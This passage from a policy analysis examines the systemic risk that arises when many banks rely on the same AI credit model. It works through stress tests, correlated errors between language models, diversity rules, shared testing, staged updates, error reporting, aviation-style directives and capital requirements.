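*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He), a later study of small investors, indicates the size of the effect. It compares five-minute intervals of the trading day that fell within an outage with those that did not, allowing for differences in recent returns, volatility and company size. During outages, retail trading volume was 5.6% lower and the number of trades 6.3% lower. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

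An outage shows that people depend on a model, because they stop doing whatever they needed it for, but it doesn't show whether the model had been right. If ChatGPT had given every investor the same wrong profit figure for a company the day before, trading could still have dropped by 5.6%. The finding about share prices is better evidence of accuracy, but it is an average over many companies. AI could make prices more informative overall and still mislead investors about one industry.

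The drop in trading may also understate dependence, since some users can switch to another assistant for an hour. LeCompte (2026) reports in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Data on several assistants could help show how far users can substitute one for another.

In the lending case, an outage would halt new loan decisions at 40 banks and leave the other 60 unaffected. Supervisors could learn from this which banks use the model, but not whether those banks had the old version or the faulty one.

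To find the error, a supervisor could apply the same method to an update. Suppose all 100 banks report their average default estimate for each class of borrower. Before the update, every bank's estimate for the affected class is 4%. Afterwards, it is 2% at the 40 banks that share the model and still 4% at the rest. The change that the update explains is

(2% − 4%) − (4% − 4%) = −2 percentage points.

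The 60 other banks serve as a comparison group. If the economy had improved, their estimates would probably have fallen too. The gap between the two groups could appear in the first reports after the update, long before the borrowers default. It would give the supervisor a reason to question the developer, though it would not prove that the new version was wrong. To detect the gap, the supervisor would have to know which banks use which version and have their estimates for narrow classes of borrower.

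### Single points of failure and model uniformity

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) treats dependence on a few AI providers and dependence on similar models as separate dangers. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote the report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole.

Cecchetti and colleagues associate a small number of providers with "single points of failure". If a provider has a software fault or is hit by ransomware, many firms lose a service that they cannot easily replace. Model uniformity means that firms use the same models or data and so take on similar risks. A flaw in a shared model, or a corrupt data update, could then make many firms fail at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this with relying on a small set of credit-scoring models, which is very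 close to the lending case. They also use "model uniformity" for firms that react alike to news, so the term covers market correlation as well as correlated error.

The distinction affects what a supervisor should measure. Traditional stress tests, they write, do not capture a shared flaw well, because the tests track how losses spread through loans between banks. Such a test uses a table with a row and a column for every bank, where each entry is the amount one bank would lose if another failed. If the 40 banks in the lending case have lent each other nothing, every entry is zero and the test shows no link between them, even though they lose money together. To capture this link, the supervisor needs another table, with a row for each bank and a column for each model, that records how many loans each bank priced with each model.

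Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that discovering a flaw can cause a crisis. After seeing a mistake, people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person. Firms may abruptly drop positions they took on a model's advice, and investors or depositors may run. Suppose a newspaper reports that 40 banks have mispriced their loans, but nobody knows by how much. Depositors might withdraw money even from banks with very few mispriced loans. A supervisor that finds a shared error would therefore want to know each bank's losses before the public hears of the error.

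### AI stress tests so far

A stress test estimates how firms would cope with an invented but plausible shock. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had told the MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable, Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reported. The Treasury Committee and Hall were both thinking mainly of market correlation.

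The Committee published replies from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank's came from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the Committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She did not commit the Bank to a single AI stress test. She described several pieces of work, which had developed further by early December:

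| Work | Stage | What goes wrong in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for the economy and financial markets | Under way in April 2026 | AI investment or adoption has damaging economic effects |
| Simulations of AI trading agents | Experiments under way in June 2026 | Agents herd and make a market fall worse |
| Cyber and operational resilience test | AI threats to be included in 2027 | Cyber incidents disrupt services |

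The economic scenarios can include large losses on loans. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank might add such scenarios to its main banking stress tests, to capture a surge in defaults by households and companies. But in that scenario borrowers default because AI has cost them their jobs or customers, and the banks' own models may be working perfectly.

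The Bank is working on the simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026) said the aim was to learn which features of an agent's design could make it herd. The simulations may also help regulators understand the risks of shared models, since researchers can vary the model and observe the effect. But the simulated agents trade in a market, where each immediately sees the effects of the others' actions, so the results may not apply to lending, where loan officers at 40 banks would not see one another's decisions.

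The 2027 exercise will test how firms respond to sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption that follows, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A bank could do well in the exercise and still be unable to tell that its credit model had become less accurate.

In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the Bank or the FCA had tested what would happen if many banks used the same faulty credit model.

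The AI Consortium may come closer to this question. The Bank and the FCA set it up in May 2025 to bring together experts from finance, technology companies and universities. Its members are studying concentration, including dependence on outside model developers, and, in a separate project, how AI is moving into areas that matter more for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment. Together, the two projects would cover something very like the lending case. But the Consortium gathers its members' views on how to manage risks, and does not itself inspect the models that banks use. Breeden wrote that the Consortium would publish a report on its work in 2026.

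### A stress test for correlated error

A test built around the lending case would need five things.

The authority needs a list of the banks that use the model, showing which decisions they use it for and which version they run. Banks' inventories would provide part of this list, and the developer and the three cloud companies could help fill the gaps.

The authority might tell the banks to assume that, since a certain date, the model has estimated a 2% default risk for one class of borrowers when the true figure is 4%. The authority has to supply the true figure itself, because if each bank forecast its own losses with the shared model, the test would repeat the error it was meant to measure.

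Suppose every bank in the country, including the 60 that use other models, has lent €200 million to the affected class. The 40 banks would have to separate the loans they priced with the faulty version from older ones, but this example assumes that they each priced all €200 million with it.

**Losses.** If a bank loses half of each loan that defaults, its expected losses exceed what it charged for by

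€200 million × (0.04 − 0.02) × 0.5 = €2 million,

or €80 million across the 40 banks. The authority would compare each bank's loss with its capital.

**Second-round effects.** Suppose the 40 banks discover the fault and stop lending to these borrowers, and each of the other 60 can lend them only 20% more. Total new lending to the class falls by 28%. Some borrowers who had counted on a new loan to repay an old one now default, and the true default rate rises from 4% to 6%. Each of the 100 banks loses another €2 million, including the 60 that never used the model. These extra losses total €200 million, two and a half times the original loss.

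The second-round figures are the least certain, because they depend on how banks and borrowers react. An authority could repeat the test under different assumptions to see which ones change the result most.

It could also work backwards to find how large an error would have to be to threaten the banks. Suppose each bank has €4 billion in loans and €400 million in capital. Even if every borrower in the affected class defaulted, a bank would lose €100 million, so an error limited to this class is unlikely to bring it down directly. A smaller error across all its loans could do more damage than the one in the lending case. If the true default rate were 3% and the model estimated 2% for everyone, each bank would lose €20 million and the 40 together would lose €800 million.

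An error that affects all borrowers is also easier to find. In a sample of 600 loans, a bank would see 18 defaults on average instead of the 12 its model predicts. If the model were correct, 18 or more defaults would occur only about 6% of the time, so many banks would at least become suspicious. The worst errors for a supervisor may be medium-sized ones, which cause large losses across the system but still look like bad luck at each bank.

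A stress test of this kind would show whether a fault could do serious harm, but it would not find a real fault, because the authority invents the one it tests. The authority could still use the list of users when a real fault is discovered.

### Is there enough evidence to justify looking?

Supervisors arguably have more urgent things to do. The Financial Stability Board wrote in October 2025 that there was "little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would threaten the system, and said two months later that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

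Some evidence suggests that AI helps. The outage study by Cheng and colleagues linked AI use to more informative share prices, and the Financial Stability Board said in 2024 that AI could reduce correlations if it helps firms develop customised trading strategies. Wu, a professor at CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, argues that chatbots mostly echo market sentiment and don't influence trading independently. But Wu adds that users who trust the chatbots' answers may act on them together and push up a share price.

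This is a good argument against claiming that AI already makes markets move together. The outage studies show that many investors depend on ChatGPT, which is a condition for such an effect but doesn't prove it exists. The argument also counts against requiring an expensive new stress test for every bank while few banks use the same model for important decisions. But Breeden expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms use more advanced AI.

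The argument is much weaker for correlated error. The evidence concerns markets, and hardly anyone has looked for shared errors elsewhere, so the lack of findings is weak evidence that they are rare. Share prices are public, so researchers can look for unusual movements without permission. But banks' default estimates are confidential, and few authorities collect data that would link them to a shared model. If 40 banks had made the same mistake last year, published studies would probably not have found it.

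Looking for shared errors need not take much work. Respondents to the Financial Stability Board's survey recommended limiting questionnaires to a few valuable questions, and one authority credited simple questions for a very high response rate to a voluntary survey. A supervisor could begin by asking each bank for the name and version of any outside model it uses to approve or price loans.

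## Remedies aimed at shared errors

A supervisor that knows 40 banks share a credit model could push some of them towards another model, organise better tests of the shared one, slow down its updates, or make the banks hold more capital against losses from its errors. Existing law permits much of this. A second supplier, the most obvious remedy, may help less than expected.

### Would a second model make different mistakes?

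Suppose a bank checks every estimate with two models from different developers, and each model is badly wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the errors have a correlation of r, the share is

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95,

which comes to about 2.6% when r is 0.5.

| Correlation r | Both models wrong | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is |
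|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 76% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, adding the second model would cut the number of cases in which the bank gets no warning to a twentieth. The number would fall only by about half if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in three sets of data: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job. For the questions, they measured how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong. Counting only these cases keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. Among the 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of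 the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared designs. The models a bank would most want for a second opinion are therefore the most likely to repeat the first model's errors. The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a value for r.

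A test of newer models on financial text does allow an estimate of r. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) gave 44 models 483 passages from American companies' annual reports and asked which accounting relationship each passage described. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 92.8% correct, or 35 errors each. Both were wrong on the same 27 passages, or 5.6% of the total, compared with the 0.5% expected if their errors had been unrelated. This puts r at about 0.75. The figure could be different in a bank, because some of the passages may be ambiguous and the test kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. At least one model was right on all but two passages, but a bank would not know in advance which model to believe.

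The evidence closest to lending comes from *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on mortgage applications. In one experiment, the models were asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, after deposits from people and companies with English or non-English names had been added. The models flagged 15.7% of the added deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Two American models, Gemini and Claude, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, each flagged all 120 deposits with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. A lender that switched from one of these American models to one of the Chinese ones would have kept the same bias.

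Models don't always have the same biases. When several of them graded assessments of merchant risk, *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found biases ranging from −0.33 to +0.77. But the fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that they make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checking model from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement.

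Even careful selection of dissimilar models has produced only modest gains in accuracy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers by how well their responses compressed together, on the theory that texts produced in similar ways share more structure. They then picked groups of five dissimilar models and had each group vote. The majority was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for groups of similar ability not chosen for diversity.

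All these studies measure lasting blind spots, whereas the lending case begins with one developer's faulty update. A competitor's model would not normally contain that update, so a second supplier should help more in the lending case than the studies suggest. It would help much less if both developers had trained on the same bad data.

### What a diversity rule would cost

In 2022 Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman proposed a law to stop one company's algorithm from dominating a sector of lending. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) proposes a milder measure, which would have systemically important institutions report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their other risk figures.

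Suppose a law lets at most 20 banks use the same credit model, so half of the 40 banks switch to another one. Suppose each model has a 10% chance per year of a fault like the one in the lending case, which costs each affected bank €2 million. The expected direct loss is 40 × €2 million × 0.1 = €8 million a year, with or without the law.

Using two models instead of one makes it less likely that many banks go wrong together. In the stress test example, total lending to the affected class fell by 28% when 40 banks stopped. If only 20 banks stop and the other 80 each lend 20% more, it falls by 4%. With one shared model, the chance of the larger fall is 10% each year. With two models, that chance is 1% if their faults are unrelated, but 5.5% if the faults have a correlation of 0.5.

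However, the banks that switch may get a worse model. If a worse model costs each of the 20 banks an extra €300,000 a year in bad decisions, the law costs €6 million a year, even in years without a fault. The gap in quality can be large. The best of the smaller, freely downloadable models that Mehra and colleagues tested made more than twice as many errors as the two leading models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms ranked applicants with language models. Firms made better hires with the latest models than with randomly chosen ones, even though the latest models' errors were more alike.

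Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They reason that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend, so a shared model should change who gets credit more than how many people get it. They also point out that developers could combine many models into one. In their hiring simulations, firms that all used the average of many separate estimates chose the best candidates, followed closely by firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single ordinary estimate came last.

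This is a good argument against an outright ban, but it concerns only the average quality of decisions. If every bank buys the same combined model, a faulty update would still reach them all. The argument also assumes a fixed amount of lending, which fails when 40 banks discover an error and cut lending at the same time. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that combining models is always practical, since someone has to build and maintain each one.

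Any legal limit on similarity would also need an agreed way to measure it. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, finds that measured similarity can change drastically with the baseline for independence and with the models and questions compared. Suppose 10% of loan applications are hard, and two models each have a 50% chance of getting a hard one wrong, independently of each other, but never err on the rest. Each model is wrong on 5% of all applications and both are wrong on 2.5%, which gives a correlation of 0.47 between their errors. A regulator that adjusted for difficulty would find no excess similarity. A bank that wants a second opinion would still care about the 2.5% of applications that both models get wrong.

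Neither the AI Act nor DORA caps the share of banks that may use one model, so a binding limit would need new legislation, though measuring the similarity between firms would not. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) suggests that supervisors repurpose their existing firm-by-firm model reviews to check whether different firms' errors move together.

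### Testing the shared model together

Banks could instead keep the shared model and test it jointly. A supervisor, or a body the banks own, would hold a large set of past loans with known outcomes and run each new version of the model on them before any bank relied on it. Pooling the samples of all 40 banks raises the chance of catching the fault in the lending case from 12% to 98%, as calculated earlier.

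Researchers have found the same kind of error in real lending data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) approximately reconstructed a financial technology company's risk model, without using race or gender, and compared its estimates with actual defaults. The scores tended to understate Black borrowers' risk of default, which the researchers could see only when they separated the results by group. According to the study, regulators could run similar audits because each loan's interest rate and outcome are usually available.

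If there is one official test, everyone may tune to it. A developer that knows the test loans can adjust its model to do well on them without improving on other loans, and banks may drop their own checks once an official one exists. Suppose each of the 40 banks has a 10% chance of examining the affected class separately. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^40, or 98.5%. If they all rely on one official test that has a 50% chance of including the class, the chance that the class is examined is 50%. A bank that examines the class may have too small a sample to confirm the fault, but nobody can find the fault without examining the class.

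*Algorithmic Intermediation* makes a stronger version of this objection. In its theoretical model of investment funds, swings in total lending grow with the square root of the correlation between the funds' forecast errors, so quadrupling the correlation doubles the swings. The paper concludes that regulators defeat their own purpose when they prescribe a standard risk model or a common stress scenario. In data on 19 emerging markets, capital flows varied more in periods of stress when algorithmic trading was more synchronised, but the result was not statistically significant.

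A shared test doesn't have to push lenders toward the same model, however. The testing body could keep its test loans secret, replace them regularly, and publish only whether a version of a model had become worse for any class of borrower. Toles and colleagues developed a way to produce fresh test cases for document checks. They generated artificial bank statements from the statistics of 300 real ones, then edited each file to fit a chosen answer, for example by adding or removing "buy now, pay later" purchases until there were exactly three. This method can't test forecasts of default, because an invented borrower has no later history to compare them with.

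Much of this is possible now. The euro area's central banks already collect data on individual loans to companies in the AnaCredit database, and DORA lets the Lead Overseer ask a critical developer for its test results. But the authority would need new powers to bar banks from using a new version until it has passed a public test, and would become partly responsible for whatever the test missed.

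### Notice and staged release

In the lending case, the banks did not know the model had changed. The simplest remedy is for the developer to announce each update in advance and keep the old version available for a while. The Financial Stability Board noted that some banks' contracts already require such notice. A stronger measure is a staged release like CrowdStrike's, in which an update reaches some customers before others.

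Releasing a credit model in stages is harder. Suppose 4 of the 40 banks get the new version a year before the others. If they notice the fault, it costs €8 million instead of €80 million. But if each checks 30 affected borrowers, they have only 120 between them. With the alarm set at seven defaults, which a correct model would reach about 1% of the time, they would catch the fault only 21% of the time. If the update is good and would save each bank €200,000 a year, the delay costs the other 36 banks €7.2 million.

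Advance notice avoids most of this waiting. With both versions available for a month, each bank could run the same applicants through both and compare the estimates. If the estimate for one class had changed sharply, the bank could keep using the old version for that class until the developer explained the change.

Developers may resist because running two versions takes more computing power and a security flaw may need fixing the same day. An exception for urgent security fixes would deal with the second problem, provided the developer informed its customers afterwards. Several developers already sell dated versions of their models that stay unchanged until a retirement date. This gives banks time to test, though a common retirement date can still move many banks to the same new version at about the same time.

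In the UK, critical suppliers must already test changes and give customers timely information, which arguably covers updates to an AI model. DORA's Lead Overseer can recommend that a critical supplier do the same. If no authority has declared a developer critical, whether it must give notice depends on the contract, so a general duty to give notice would require a new rule.

### Reporting errors to a common body

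Banks could also report suspected model errors, without handing over customer data, to a common body that sorts them by model and version. In the lending case, each bank's test has a 12% chance of raising an alarm. If the body investigated whenever at least three of the 40 banks reported an alarm about the same version, it would catch the fault 86% of the time. A correct model would trigger an investigation about 6% of the time. Requiring at least four reports would lower these figures to 70% and 1%.

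The results depend heavily on how many banks take part. If only 20 of the 40 report, there would be three or more alarms only 42% of the time. This is the best reason to make reporting compulsory, but banks have understandable worries. A report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, and a leak could frighten depositors before anyone knew how large the losses were.

The United States deals with a similar reluctance among pilots by letting them report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A financial version of this system could hide banks' names from their competitors and the developer, and promise that an honest report would not in itself lead to a penalty.

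Supervisors could start a voluntary scheme for reporting model errors under their existing powers to request information. DORA's provision on sharing information between firms covers cyber threats, not ordinary model errors. A compulsory scheme would need a duty to report wrong outputs even when they do not meet DORA's definition of an incident.

### One order for every user

After someone confirms a fault, the other users have to stop relying on the faulty version. Cecchetti and colleagues compare AI with aircraft, another technology that developed quickly and is now heavily regulated worldwide. They do not discuss how aviation authorities deal with a shared defect, the part of the comparison that fits the lending case best.

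When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which binds everyone who operates that type. Airlines do not each have to discover the defect, and an airline must comply even if its own aircraft have had no trouble.

An order that binds every user of a flawed system works only if the remedy it prescribes is adequate. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its flight control software, responding to a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive the following month, but it only required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual and did not change the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. Within days of the second, authorities around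 the world grounded the aircraft, the European regulator through an airworthiness directive and the FAA through an emergency order. The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, after a further directive required new software that compares two sensors, among other changes.

A directive in the lending case might require all 40 banks to return to the previous version for the affected class and to identify every loan they priced with the faulty version. Suppose one bank finds the fault after six months, the directive follows a month later, and the other 39 banks would otherwise have kept using the faulty version for the full year. If those 39 lend at a steady pace, the directive prevents five-twelfths of their losses, or about €32.5 million.

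The comparison with aviation fails in several ways:

- A crash is impossible to miss, whereas someone would have to prove that the default estimates were wrong.
- Aviation authorities know who operates each aircraft, but no register shows which banks use which version of a model.
- An aircraft on the ground is safe. A bank that stops lending may harm the borrowers whom the directive is supposed to protect.
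- A defect in an aircraft type usually matters to every operator, while a model that misjudges borrowers may be perfectly good at summarising documents. A directive would have to cover a particular use, not the whole model.

A developer that runs its own model can restore the old version for all its customers within hours, whereas mechanics had to prepare hundreds of aircraft one by one.

The Commission's power under the AI Act to have a systemic-risk model withdrawn comes closest to a directive, but it applies to the developer. DORA applies to the banks, but only through separate decisions by their supervisors. Those supervisors could coordinate and send 40 similar orders. A single order binding every user of a model, including firms outside finance, would need a new law.

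### Capital, trading halts and a stake for developers

The remedies so far require someone to find or prevent the error. Capital helps even if nobody does, because it absorbs the loss whatever the cause. In the stress test example, each bank had far more capital than it lost.

Cecchetti and colleagues propose recalibrating banks' capital and liquidity requirements for a financial system that uses AI widely. Supervisors could also use Pillar 2, an existing mechanism, to set extra requirements for a bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently. The researchers consider existing tools largely sufficient once adjusted, but add that provider concentration and model uniformity may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

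Capital rules mostly measure risk one bank at a time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the capital needed to cover losses from a group of 256 AI agents with 99% confidence. If the agents fail independently, their losses largely average out and $153 per agent is enough. If they share a base model, the figure is $782, about five times as much. A supervisor could account for this by raising a bank's capital requirement as more banks use the same model. Pillar 2 does not clearly allow that, because a bank can use the shared model carefully and still add to the common risk.

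Requiring extra capital may also lead banks to charge borrowers more or lend less. And it can fail when the shared model is wrong, which is the situation it is meant for. Some large banks use their own default estimates to calculate how much capital they need. If the shared model supplies those estimates and they are too low, the capital requirement will be too low as well. A fixed add-on that doesn't depend on the model's output would avoid this.

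For financial markets, Cecchetti and colleagues suggest wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far, and a review of whether central banks can lend quickly enough to a broader range of institutions. Exchanges already have circuit breakers, which would help if many firms' models led them to sell the same asset at once. They would not help in the lending case, because the mispriced loans are not traded. Central bank lending could help if depositors ran from the 40 banks after the news came out, but it would not cover the losses.

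They also propose "level of sophistication" requirements, which would make institutions show that they understand the risks of the AI they use, and "skin-in-the-game" requirements, which would give AI developers a financial stake in the results. If the developer in the lending case had to cover 10% of its customers' losses, the faulty update would cost it €8 million, so it would have a good reason to compare the two versions on past loans before releasing the update. Such a rule could backfire if only the largest developers could afford the liability, because banks would then have even fewer models to choose from. Developers might also buy insurance, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the risk could then build up among insurers.

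A bank can already ask an AI developer to share liability in their contract, if it has the bargaining power. Making this compulsory would require new legislation that clearly sets out who is responsible when a model causes harm. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, the EU authorities that oversee financial stability could not impose it themselves, because AI developers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU.
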